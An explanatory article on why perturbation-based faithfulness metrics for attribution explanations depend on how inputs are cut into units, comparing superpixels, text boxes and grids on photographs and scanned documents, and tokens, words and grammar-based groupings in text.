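# Why perturbation metrics for explanations do not carry over from images to text, time series and EEG

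## How perturbation metrics work and what they require of a unit

A neural network that classifies photographs, grades film reviews or looks for seizures in brain recordings outputs a score for each class but no explanation of the scores. Attribution methods try to explain a particular prediction by giving each part of the input a number for its importance to that prediction. People usually display a photograph's attribution as a heatmap over the picture. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

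So someone has to check the attributions, and there is no answer key: if anyone knew which parts of the input a large network really used, nobody would need the attribution. A perturbation metric replaces the answer key with an experiment:

1. Cut the input into units and rank them by attributed importance.
2. Remove the top unit. Most networks expect an input of fixed size, so this usually means putting something else in its place, such as grey pixels, zeros or noise. The choice of filler is the replacement rule.
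3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it first predicted.
4. Continue down the ranking and average the drops in output.

If the top-ranked units really mattered to the model, the output should fall early and far.

Perturbation metrics test faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A heatmap that outlines a cat looks plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network used the carpet to recognise the cat.

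Researchers developed these metrics on images and then applied them to other kinds of data, including text, time series and EEG. A language model takes in text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a patient's heart rate minute by minute. An EEG (electroencephalogram) is a recording of the brain's electrical activity, with one time series for each electrode on the scalp. The problems with all three begin at step 1, which requires the input to consist of units that can be removed.

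### From flipped pixels to deleted words

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues (2015) tested their own attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on small scans of handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these scans is black or white. The researchers scaled black to 1 and white to −1, and flipped a pixel by reversing its sign. The score for the correct digit dropped fast when they flipped the pixels with the highest attributions first, and much more slowly when they began with pixels whose attribution was close to zero.

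Flipping pixels can add evidence as well as remove it. When Bach and colleagues flipped the top-ranked blank pixels of a 3, the result was an 8, so the change had destroyed evidence for one class and created evidence for another. Flipping also doesn't carry over to photographs, because their pixels have no opposite value. Bach and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that photographs might need a different mask for each category, since a grey box hides a flower well enough but does little to hide a grey road.

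Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, moved the test to photographs under the name of region perturbation. They replaced square patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, going through the first 100 patches in order of attribution, which altered 15.7% of each picture. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated it ten times to even out the randomness. Their summary score is

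AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], with k running from 0 to L,

averaged over all images. Here x₀ is the untouched image, xₖ the image after k removals, f the model's score for the class and L the number of removals. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The curve plots the output against the number of removals, and the earlier it falls, the larger the area above it. This removal order is most relevant first, or MoRF. In the opposite order, least relevant first or LeRF, a faithful attribution should keep the curve high for as long as possible.

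Any damage to a picture tends to lower the score, so Samek and colleagues also removed patches in random order as a baseline. LRP did best on all three datasets. An older method based on gradients (how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly) did worse than the random order on one of them.

For text, the version that stuck came from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness the benchmark has two other scores. Let m be the model's probability for the class it predicted on the full text x, and r the set of tokens that the attribution ranks highest:

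comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing r weakens the prediction, and (confusingly, given the name) low sufficiency, because r alone gives nearly the same prediction. For attributions that score every token, the benchmark averages each metric over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. These averages are also called AOPC in the benchmark.

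The results on film reviews show why one wants both kinds of score. Attention weights, the weights with which a network combines its tokens, agreed best with the human markings: 0.417 on a scale up to 1, against 0.280 for a method called LIME. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, with random token scores at 0.058. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offered their formulas as a starting point. The formulas have lasted all the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists them among the common metrics, next to AOPC and a pair of curves that Sarpong and Commey trace to work by Petsiuk and colleagues on images. With equal steps, the areas under these two curves come to roughly

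deletion score = 1/L · Σₖ f(xₖ)

insertion score = 1/L · Σₖ f(yₖ), with k running from 1 to L in both.

The deletion curve is the MoRF curve scored by the area under it, so a lower score is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty input, such as a heavily blurred image, and yₖ is that input with the k top-ranked units put back. It is also scored by the area under the curve, but a higher score is better.

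### LIME and Shapley values

Two attribution methods that appear often in this field also work by removing units. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes both. The first, LIME, uses an algorithm to divide a photograph into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels. It turns random selections of superpixels grey, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results, with altered pictures close to the original counting for more. A superpixel's attribution is its weight in that formula.

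Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the units of an input, which join one at a time, and the payoff is the model's output. A unit's Shapley value is the change in output when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. With d units there are 2^d combinations to try, which becomes unworkable beyond about 20 units, so in practice programs sample them. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for doing so.

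Both methods describe the model by a sum, as Sarpong and Commey point out:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

where each z is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is an attribution. Whether a sum can describe the model at all depends partly on how one has cut up the input.

### Four regions

Suppose a picture has four regions, A, B, C and D, and the model's output for "dog" is 0.9. Removing A lowers the output by 0.5, B by 0.2, C by 0.1 and D by nothing, regardless of which other regions are missing. Suppose instead that A shows the dog's head and B shows its reflection in a window, and that either one is enough for the model to detect the dog. Removing only A or only B then leaves the output unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 0.7. Removing C or D has the same effect as before.

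| Picture | Removal order | Output after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | A, B, C, D | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Separate effects | D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| A and B share evidence | A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.575 |
| A and B share evidence | D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.25 |

(These figures average over the four removals, as Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, do for comprehensiveness. The formula of Samek and colleagues also counts the untouched picture, which would turn 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.56 and 0.24. The winner stays the same, but one can't compare AOPC values across papers without checking.)

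When the regions have separate effects, the metric works as intended, and the order A, B, C, D scores 0.70. When they share evidence, the same order scores only 0.575, although no other order scores higher. The drop comes from the change in the picture, not from a worse attribution. A random order scores 0.50 on average for the first picture and about 0.35 for the second, so the correct order beats chance by 0.20 in the first and 0.22 in the second. This is a good reason to report the random baseline every time.

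The insertion score moves the other way. Putting A back restores all the shared evidence at once, so the average output while inserting A, B, C, D rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

The two ERASER scores can contradict each other, as they do for the explanations "A" and "C" of the second picture. Removing A changes nothing and removing C lowers the output by 0.1, so C scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only A leaves an output of 0.8 and keeping only C leaves 0.2, so A scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third metric, infidelity. Chan and colleagues found a reversal in practice when they compared four attribution methods on one sentence from a film review. LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top tokens one has to delete before the predicted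 class changes.

### What a unit has to be like

"Unit" has meant two things so far. The explanation unit is the piece of input that receives one importance number. The scoring unit is the piece that the metric removes in one step. For Samek and colleagues, the explanation unit was a pixel and the scoring unit was a patch of 81 pixels. In ERASER, the explanation unit is a token and the scoring unit is a batch of tokens. Where the two differ, the evaluator has to combine many importance numbers into one, and the method of combining them can change the ranking. For example, a patch with one very high-scoring pixel ranks above a patch of uniformly moderate scores if the evaluator takes the maximum, but may rank below it if the evaluator takes the mean. The five requirements below apply mainly to the scoring unit, though much the same requirements apply to the explanation units in LIME and SHAP.

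**A unit needs boundaries that can be stated**, so that another researcher can cut the same input in the same way, because the cut affects the score. Dividing the irrelevant region D of the first picture into ten pieces raises the AOPC for the correct order from 0.70 to 0.77. The score rises because there are more steps at the end during which the output is already low, not because the model or the attribution has improved. A square grid trivially meets this requirement, as does a published algorithm with its settings.

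A perturbation metric has to remove part of an input and still leave a normal input. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been taught how to handle one full of grey holes, which is an out-of-distribution input. Its output may fall because the hole covered something important or because the input is strange, and the metric can't separate these two causes. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an example in which parts of a photo of a flatworm are masked. One standard network labelled the photo a crossword puzzle when the masked squares were scattered at random, and gave other wrong labels when they were not. A vision transformer, which has a different design, kept the right label or gave a reasonable one, so the size of the problem depends partly on the model. It also depends on the filler, and no filler is neutral for every image. Black pixels, for example, are evidence when the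 object is a black camera.

One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to train a new model on the altered data. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, but each point on the curve requires a full training run, and the retrained model is not the one whose prediction needed explaining. Another remedy is to include removals in the original model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness using only the kinds of removal that the model was trained on.

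"Independent" can refer to two different properties here. **Statistical independence** is a property of the data and means that the content of a removed unit cannot be guessed from the units that remain. Where it fails, removing the unit doesn't remove the information, just as the dog's reflection still reveals the dog. The meaning of "absent" also becomes ambiguous, because one can fill the gap without regard to its surroundings or with whatever they make likely. Sarpong and Commey note that these two definitions agree only when the units are mutually independent. Otherwise the Shapley values can differ, in some cases by an arbitrary factor.

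**Additivity** is a property of the model's response. It holds when the effect of removing two units together equals the sum of their separate effects. Sarpong and Commey use a tiny model, the product x₁·x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, which shows that one property can hold without the other. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 1, where additivity would require a drop of 2. Yet x₁ and x₂ could be statistically independent, like two separate coin tosses. The sum x₁ + x₂ is the reverse case if x₁ always equals x₂ in the data. The effects add up, but each input determines the other, and a pair in which only one is zero never occurs in the data. Both properties fail in the picture of the dog and its reflection.

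The harm from a lack of additivity depends on the metric. AOPC uses only the ranking, so it suffers indirectly, through the delayed drop in the table. Other metrics use the attribution values themselves. The German research centre DFKI keeps a catalogue of metrics that includes a family of these, some of which add up the attributions of the removed units and compare the total with the actual change in output. Infidelity, which belongs to this family, is the average squared gap between the change that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs. For the dog and its reflection, that gap can't be zero for every removal. A and B would each need a value of 0, because removing either alone does nothing, but their values would also have to add up to 0.7, because removing both changes the output by that much. Shapley values assign 0.35 to each, which predicts the change correctly when both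 are removed but not when only one is.

Perturbation metrics need units of comparable size, because removing a large unit removes more of the input than removing a small one. A method that ranks large units first may therefore look better than it is. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* similarly argues that the standard metrics for text can be unfair to some methods, because different attributions lead to the removal of different amounts of information. Setting the amount to remove as a percentage doesn't entirely solve this. The texts in ERASER average 16 tokens in one dataset and 4,761 in another, so the top 1% is less than one token in the first and about 48 tokens in the second. A random baseline also has to remove units of the same size, or the comparison means little.

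These requirements conflict. Merging the dog and its reflection into one unit would restore additivity, since the merged unit has an effect of 0.7 whatever happens to C and D. But removing that unit would leave a hole twice as big and make the altered photo less normal, the units would no longer be of similar size, and the metric could no longer test whether the attribution was right to rank A above B.

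## Photographs and scanned documents: where superpixels work and where they fail

Photographs come close to having ready-made units, because an algorithm can divide them into superpixels that roughly follow the objects they show. LIME relies on superpixels to explain image classifiers, and some perturbation metrics use them too. The same algorithms run on scanned documents, but the resulting superpixels have little to do with how a page is organised.

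### How SLIC and Quickshift group pixels

Both algorithms treat a pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position. Pixels that lie close together in this five-dimensional space go into the same superpixel. The better-known algorithm, SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), works like this:

1. Spread k centres evenly over the picture, where k is the number of superpixels wanted.
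2. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, counting both colour and position.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres settle.

The distance in step 2 is

distance² = (colour difference)² + m² · (distance in the picture / S)²

where S is the initial spacing of the centres and m is a setting called compactness. A high m gives tidy, nearly square superpixels. A low m lets them follow the colours closely, with ragged borders.

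Quickshift estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in the five-dimensional space, then links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser region. It cuts every link longer than a maximum set by the user, and the clusters that remain are the superpixels. The user does not set the number of superpixels, so a busy picture can end up with far more of them than a plain one.

Superpixels suit photographs because an object usually differs in colour from its background, so a border that follows a change in colour tends to follow the object's edge. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) gives this as a main reason for using them. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) adds that superpixel algorithms do not use class labels, so the partition does not depend on what the network learned.

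### The case for superpixels

A single pixel is a poor unit for a photograph because nearly all its information can be inferred from its neighbours. Rieger and Hansen (2020) designed the perturbation metric IROF (iterative removal of features) to address this problem. IROF cuts a photograph into about 300 SLIC superpixels, ranks them by the average attribution of their pixels, replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour, and measures the area over the curve.

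Rieger and Hansen also tested the metric itself, which few people had done. They reasoned that a useful metric should separate a real attribution from random guessing, so they removed the top 10% of units ranked by each and compared the damage with a t-test. On 40 photographs, using a simple gradient attribution, IROF gave a p-value of 0.000004, the square patches of Samek and colleagues gave 0.009, and single pixels replaced with the mean colour gave 0.04. A smaller p-value means the difference is harder to put down to chance, so superpixels gave much stronger evidence from the same photographs that the attribution differed from random guessing.

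This is good evidence, but two other results in the paper show that the advantage of superpixels depends partly on the replacement rule. Filling the superpixels with black instead of the mean colour raised the p-value to 0.12, no better than with single pixels. Black did work in a further test with 50 photographs and other attribution methods, though less well than the mean colour.

The other result is that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network, scored well above chance. On ResNet-50, a standard network, a random order had an IROF score of 65.5, the edge detector 75.6 and the best attribution method 78.5. The edge detector thus covered more than three quarters of the distance between chance and the best method. On photographs of skin lesions, it even beat two of the attribution methods. Superpixels separate attributions from chance, which is an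 easy test, more convincingly than they separate good attributions from mediocre ones.

In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared superpixels with the regions found by Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects, and superpixels usually scored better. They ranked the units with their own attribution method on 5,000 photographs for each classifier. For the classifier CLIP, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.093 with superpixels and 0.191 with Segment Anything, and the insertion score (higher is better) was 0.744 and 0.715. Superpixels also had the better scores on both measures for a second classifier, but for a third, LanguageBind, Segment Anything had the better insertion score, 0.669 against 0.606. Chen and colleagues attribute Segment Anything's generally weaker results to regions that were too large and combined evidence for and against the class.

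Superpixels are still statistically dependent on one another, as pixels are. Two neighbouring superpixels on a dog's back, for example, carry a lot of information about each other. Rieger and Hansen limited their proposal to natural images. They wrote that text and EEG have no natural division into meaningful, independent segments, and left the problem to future research.

### A photograph has many reasonable partitions

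Giraud and Clément (2024), in *Superpixel Segmentation*, call the task ill-posed, meaning that it has no single well-defined solution. Each superpixel should contain similar colours, but superpixels should also have similar sizes and regular shapes. These aims conflict wherever a picture contains a thin object, such as a rope or a mast. An algorithm can acceptably either trace the rope as a long, irregular region or keep its shapes regular and merge the rope with the sky.

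In a broader comparison, *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (Barcelos, Belém et al., 2024) rated 20 approaches on nine criteria and similarly found trade-offs between them. *SUPERVISE* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026) extended the comparison to 31 methods and also states that no partition is uniquely optimal.

Walther and colleagues also found practical problems. In one example, two methods were both set to produce 350 superpixels, but one produced 356 and the other 427. Even SLIC's published accuracy at 500 superpixels varies from 0.946 to 0.959 between papers. Accuracy here is the share of pixels labelled correctly when each superpixel takes the label of the object it overlaps most. The difference is small, but it comes from implementation and settings, not from the algorithm. So writing "we used SLIC" does not quite meet the requirement that another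 researcher be able to cut the input in the same way.

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested how much the choice matters for explanations. It took attribution methods apart and recombined their components in more than 300 ways, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. It scored each combination by the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) had proposed this subtraction because both areas depend on how much damage the filler does, and the subtraction cancels much of that dependence.

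Pihlgren and Främling compared a grid of 7 by 7 squares with SLIC set to 49 centres, which gives about the same number of segments. Switching from the grid to SLIC raised the score by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points for four ways of calculating attributions, including those of LIME and SHAP. Switching between those four calculations with the same partition changed the score by at most 1.2 points. A fifth method did worse, but they tested it only with the simplest ways of choosing which segments to hide. The number of altered pictures had a larger effect than the partition or the calculation. With random sampling, LIME's score rose from 6.8% with 50 pictures to 25.8% with several thousand.

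This study removed pixels in ten equal steps, whichever partition the explanation had used. SLIC's advantage over the grid therefore can't come from a difference in how the explanations were scored, which makes this the cleanest evidence for superpixels on photographs.

Blücher and colleagues found that superpixel shape had little effect when they removed units at random and recorded how far each design choice shifted the average output. The replacement rule shifted it by 0.188, the number of superpixels by 0.074, the model by 0.055 and the shape of the superpixels by 0.037. This need not contradict Pihlgren and Främling, who measured how well the explanations rank the pixels. Random removal measures how much harm the masking does, and shape can have little effect on that while still affecting the ranking.

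*PAMI* (2023) describes an attribution method that avoids relying on a single partition by running several superpixel algorithms and averaging the resulting heatmaps. This makes an explanation less dependent on one algorithm's borders, but a metric that removes whole units still requires a choice of units.

### What happens on a scanned page

On a printed page, brightness changes sharply around each letter but not around a paragraph, column or table cell. Print also consists almost entirely of thin strokes, which make superpixels ill-posed. SLIC produces superpixels of roughly similar size, so many of them fall on blank paper, where there are no colour differences to follow and position alone determines the borders.

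Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the consequences for LIME. They used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. They trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that look alike and that the network often confused.

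In the altered pages that LIME needs, black covered the hidden regions, and every region had an even chance of staying visible. The researchers varied the number of altered pages from 100 to 8,000. They changed the regions as follows:

- Quickshift and SLIC superpixels.
- Text boxes, the rectangles that character-recognition software draws around pieces of text. The paper between the boxes is not a unit.
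- A plain grid of 4 by 4 cells, which ignores the content of the page.
- Text boxes plus the rest of the page, with the rest either left as one piece or cut up by a grid.

They scored each version in four ways. Repeatability is the average rank correlation between explanations of the same page from separate runs. Surrogate fit (R²) is the share of variation in the model's output that LIME's linear formula accounts for. Insertion and deletion are the usual areas under the curve, with each version's regions as the scoring units. The last column of the table is insertion minus deletion.

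| Regions | Repeatability | Surrogate fit | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes + rest as one piece | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
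| Text boxes + 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes + 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes + 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes + 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Text boxes used alone have by far the best insertion and deletion scores. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions matching a document's structure give more stable and more faithful explanations than superpixels. However, the scores vary a lot between pages. The standard deviation of the insertion score is 0.303 for text boxes and 0.244 for SLIC.

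LIME's formula is a sum over regions, so the R² of the surrogate fit is also a fairly direct test of additivity. R² was 0.218 with SLIC superpixels and only 0.571 with the best partition, so no way of dividing these pages made the network's output close to a sum of separate effects.

### Quickshift against the grid

The deletion column contains an oddity. Quickshift scores 0.073, which is better than the grid's 0.126, yet on insertion it loses by 0.080 to 0.589. (Telnoff and colleagues give the grid's deletion score as 0.389 in their discussion, but their results table has 0.126. They suggest that coarse cells bundle evidence with blank background, and the lower figure weakens the case for this.)

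The subtraction in the last column helps explain the oddity. If both curves use the same filler and the same units, restoring the top-ranked units first produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as removing the bottom-ranked units first. Insertion minus deletion is then the same kind of quantity as the SRG of Blücher and colleagues. A random order scores zero on average, because its reverse is also random. The study reports no random baseline, so this zero is a useful reference point.

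Quickshift's 0.007 is therefore about what shuffling its regions would give. Its low deletion score probably has little to do with the explanation. Black fragments scattered over a page seem to ruin the prediction in almost any order, so the output falls quickly when they appear and stays low until nearly all of them are gone. Deletion alone would have ranked Quickshift above the grid.

Black may be a particularly harsh filler for paper, since it is also the colour of ink. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that the obvious alternative, filling a segment with its own average colour, may fail to hide a nearly uniform segment. Blank paper would stay blank, and the metric would record no effect from removing it.

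### How much is due to the number of units?

Telnoff and colleagues found that repeatability falls as the number of regions rises. This is expected, because LIME has to estimate one weight per region from the same number of altered pages. The most repeatable explanations in the table come from the 4×4 grid, which has only 16 regions and ignores the document's structure, so repeatability is weak evidence that text boxes are meaningful units.

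The last four rows are close to a controlled experiment, because the text boxes stay intact and only the paper around them is cut more finely. Insertion falls from 0.522 to 0.266, and with the two finest grids it is below SLIC's 0.374. Deletion ends up at 0.090, almost the same as SLIC's 0.089. So keeping the text intact does not prevent the problems caused by too many pieces, and much of SLIC's disadvantage may come from its fineness rather than from badly placed borders.

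Still, the number of units can't be the whole story. Invoices and forms usually contain more than 16 pieces of text, so text boxes probably beat the grid despite having more units. Adding just one unit to the text boxes, the rest of the page, cut insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and made the order score worse than a random one. Cutting that same area into grid cells then brought insertion back up to 0.522. The study does not explain this collapse. The extra unit is probably far larger than any text box, which breaks the requirement of comparable size, and it also makes the paper between the boxes removable for the first time. (The surrogate fit for this version is the best in the table, so a formula that fits well does not guarantee a ranking that scores well.)

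On photographs, the number of units seems to matter less, at least within a moderate range. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of superpixels from 49 to 100, the deletion score improved from 0.128 to 0.120 and the insertion score only from 0.746 to 0.749. But their method searches for a good order step by step instead of estimating all the weights at once, so extra units may affect it less than they affect LIME.

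### Scoring the explanation or the partition

Each row of the table uses a different partition, which changes both the regions LIME explains and the regions the metric removes. Text boxes may score well because LIME finds the important text more reliably, because blacking out a whole line of text is a more effective intervention than blacking out a fragment, or both. The published scores are not enough to determine which.

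Telnoff and colleagues argue that segmentation is part of the explanation method, not neutral preprocessing. This is reasonable, since a person looking at the heatmap sees the regions as well as their colours. It justifies varying the explanation units, but the scoring units could still stay fixed. Pihlgren and Främling did roughly this on photographs, and SLIC kept its lead over the grid. A similar test on documents would remove equal shares of the page at each step, match the number of SLIC superpixels to the number of text boxes, and report results for a random removal order on each partition. Without such a test, the results support using text boxes with LIME, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the attributions.

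Even when the scoring units are fixed, the choice of unit can change how attribution methods rank. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) observes that a method good at finding a few decisive pixels may do well when the metric removes pixels and poorly when it removes segments. A method that finds the right general area may do the reverse. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two metrics test importance at different scales.

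### The identification codes

A flaw in the dataset provides the most practical argument for text boxes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found identification codes from the lawsuits on 92% of the scanned pages, and the codes differ between categories. A classifier given only features of the codes was right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 equally common categories. One of the best document classifiers lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when Larson and Leach removed the codes.

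A network that sorts invoices by the code in the margin has learned a shortcut that will fail on any other company's invoices. Exposing such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to explain a model. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as the regions, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10 its average rank was about 39, and on one page it was 71st. Someone reading the SLIC heatmaps would probably have missed the code.

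The researchers blame superpixels that are too coarse for such a small target, so the code merges with the paper around it and doesn't get its own weight. In another example, SLIC split the code over several superpixels, but the code still stood out because the network relied on it so heavily. Superpixels can therefore be too large to isolate the code and also too numerous across the page for LIME to estimate their weights reliably.

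The comparison is somewhat one-sided because it uses the 15 pages on which text boxes had already ranked the code first. Telnoff and colleagues don't report how often SLIC ranked a code first when text boxes did not. Blacking out only the code on each page and recording the change in output would test this directly, without dividing up the rest of the page. Independent results from Larson and Leach make it likely that the text boxes were right, although those results concern other classifiers.

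Text boxes also suit this shortcut because the shortcut is text. If the network relied on a logo, a punched hole or the ruled lines of a form, text boxes alone could not assign that feature any importance, because it would not belong to any unit. The boxes depend on the software that draws them. Larson and Leach found that changing the character-recognition software shifted the accuracy of text-reading classifiers by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. They did not test explanations, but software that reads a page differently may well draw different boxes. A study that uses text boxes therefore needs to name the program and its settings, just as one that uses SLIC does.

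## Text: tokens, words, phrases or sentences as units

In English text, spaces separate words and full stops separate sentences, so finding these units doesn't require a clustering algorithm, as dividing up a photograph can. But these boundaries are conventions of writing, and they don't always match the tokens that a language model processes or the units that carry meaning.

### Words and parts of words

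Cutting words into smaller tokens keeps the vocabulary manageable and lets a model handle an unfamiliar word by breaking it into familiar parts. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) give the example "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", which has eight words but ten tokens because the tokeniser (the program that cuts up the text) splits "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa" and "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas".

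Half a word is a poor unit because, like a single pixel, it can be guessed from the rest of the input. For example, removing "ayas" from "Himalayas" removes almost no information, and it leaves a string that rarely occurs in normal text. Splitting a word can also spread its importance thinly over its tokens, although *ICE* (2026) found that tokenisation alone does not explain why faithfulness varies between languages. *ICE* also found that deleting tokens can give different results from replacing them with other text.

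Amara and colleagues suggest either averaging the attributions of a word's tokens or treating the whole word as a single player when calculating Shapley values. Averaging still relies on measurements from inputs that contain half-words. It also understates the importance of split words. If the effects of "Himal" and "ayas" add up, the effect of the word is their sum, not their average. Treating the word as one player avoids both problems, because its tokens are always kept or removed together.

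Word boundaries are also easy to state, at least in languages that put spaces between words. Chinese doesn't, so an evaluator has to choose and report a segmentation program, as with superpixels. The more serious problem is that the effects of words depend on one another.

### "Not bad"

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The film is not bad" and outputs a score for "positive". The figures are invented:

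| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.80 |
| Without "not" | 0.15 |
| Without "bad" | 0.55 |
| Without both | 0.50 |

Removing "not" lowers the output by 0.65, removing "bad" lowers it by 0.25, and removing both lowers it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, removing both would lower the output by 0.90, which is more than its starting value of 0.80.

In the photograph of the dog and its reflection, removing either region alone did nothing, because the two duplicated each other. Here each word has a large effect alone, because "not" reverses "bad". One can write the four outputs as a formula in which n and b are 1 if "not" and "bad" are present and 0 if they are absent:

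output = 0.50 + 0.05·n − 0.35·b + 0.60·n·b

The largest term, 0.60, belongs to the combination of "not" and "bad". An attribution with one number per word can't represent this term separately, so each method has to assign it to the individual words. Removing one word at a time credits the full 0.60 to each word, which gives 0.65 for "not" and 0.25 for "bad". Shapley values split it equally, which gives 0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". "Bad" therefore counts for the positive prediction under the first method and against it under the second, although both calculations are correct.

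The perturbation curve can also fall and then rise. Removing "not" first lowers the output to 0.15, and then removing "bad" as well raises it to 0.50. Merging the two words into one unit with an effect of 0.30 avoids this dip but hides what each word contributed, as with the dog and its reflection.

The same problem occurs in real reviews. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes a long negative film review in which the decisive phrase is "very little positive". The attribution method Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase, while other methods tended to highlight isolated tokens such as "positive". Someone who saw only "positive" highlighted could not tell why the model called the review negative.

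### Using grammar to choose the combinations

Grammar is an obvious guide to which words belong together. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, use it to explain how a language model predicts the next word of a sentence. Their method still gives one number to each word, but it restricts the combinations in which it tests the word:

1. Run a parser, a program that draws the sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. The main verb is usually at the top.
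2. Number the levels of the tree from the top down.
3. Let each word join only combinations that fill the tree from the top. These contain every word above some level and any selection of words from that level, and they never reach below the level of the word being tested.
4. Average the changes in the model's output when the word joins.

For "The film is not bad", a parser would typically put "is" at the top, "film", "not" and "bad" on the second level, and "the" on the third. "Bad" then joins 5 combinations instead of the 16 that ordinary Shapley values require. This saves computation and avoids some odd fragments, such as "the not". But because the tree puts "not" and "bad" side by side without making them a unit, "not" is present in only two of the five combinations, and most of the tests still measure "bad" without the word that reverses its meaning.

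To test the method, Amara and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of each sentence's words and measured the total drop in probability of the ten likeliest next tokens. A smaller drop is better. These are the results for a dataset of general statements:

| Attribution method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.283 |
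| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap was the best of these on Mistral 7B, where two standard methods did worse than random scores. The same two methods beat SyntaxShap on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The pattern was the same on a second dataset of sentences from everyday stories. Using grammar thus seems to help with some models, but these results don't show that it identifies better units in general.

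Using the tree also has drawbacks. Unlike ordinary Shapley values, SyntaxShap's values don't add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty one, which matters for metrics such as infidelity that use the size of the attributions. The method also depends on a correct parse. Amara and colleagues recommend it only for English sentences with simple grammar, and they handle one sentence at a time, so connections between sentences may get lost.

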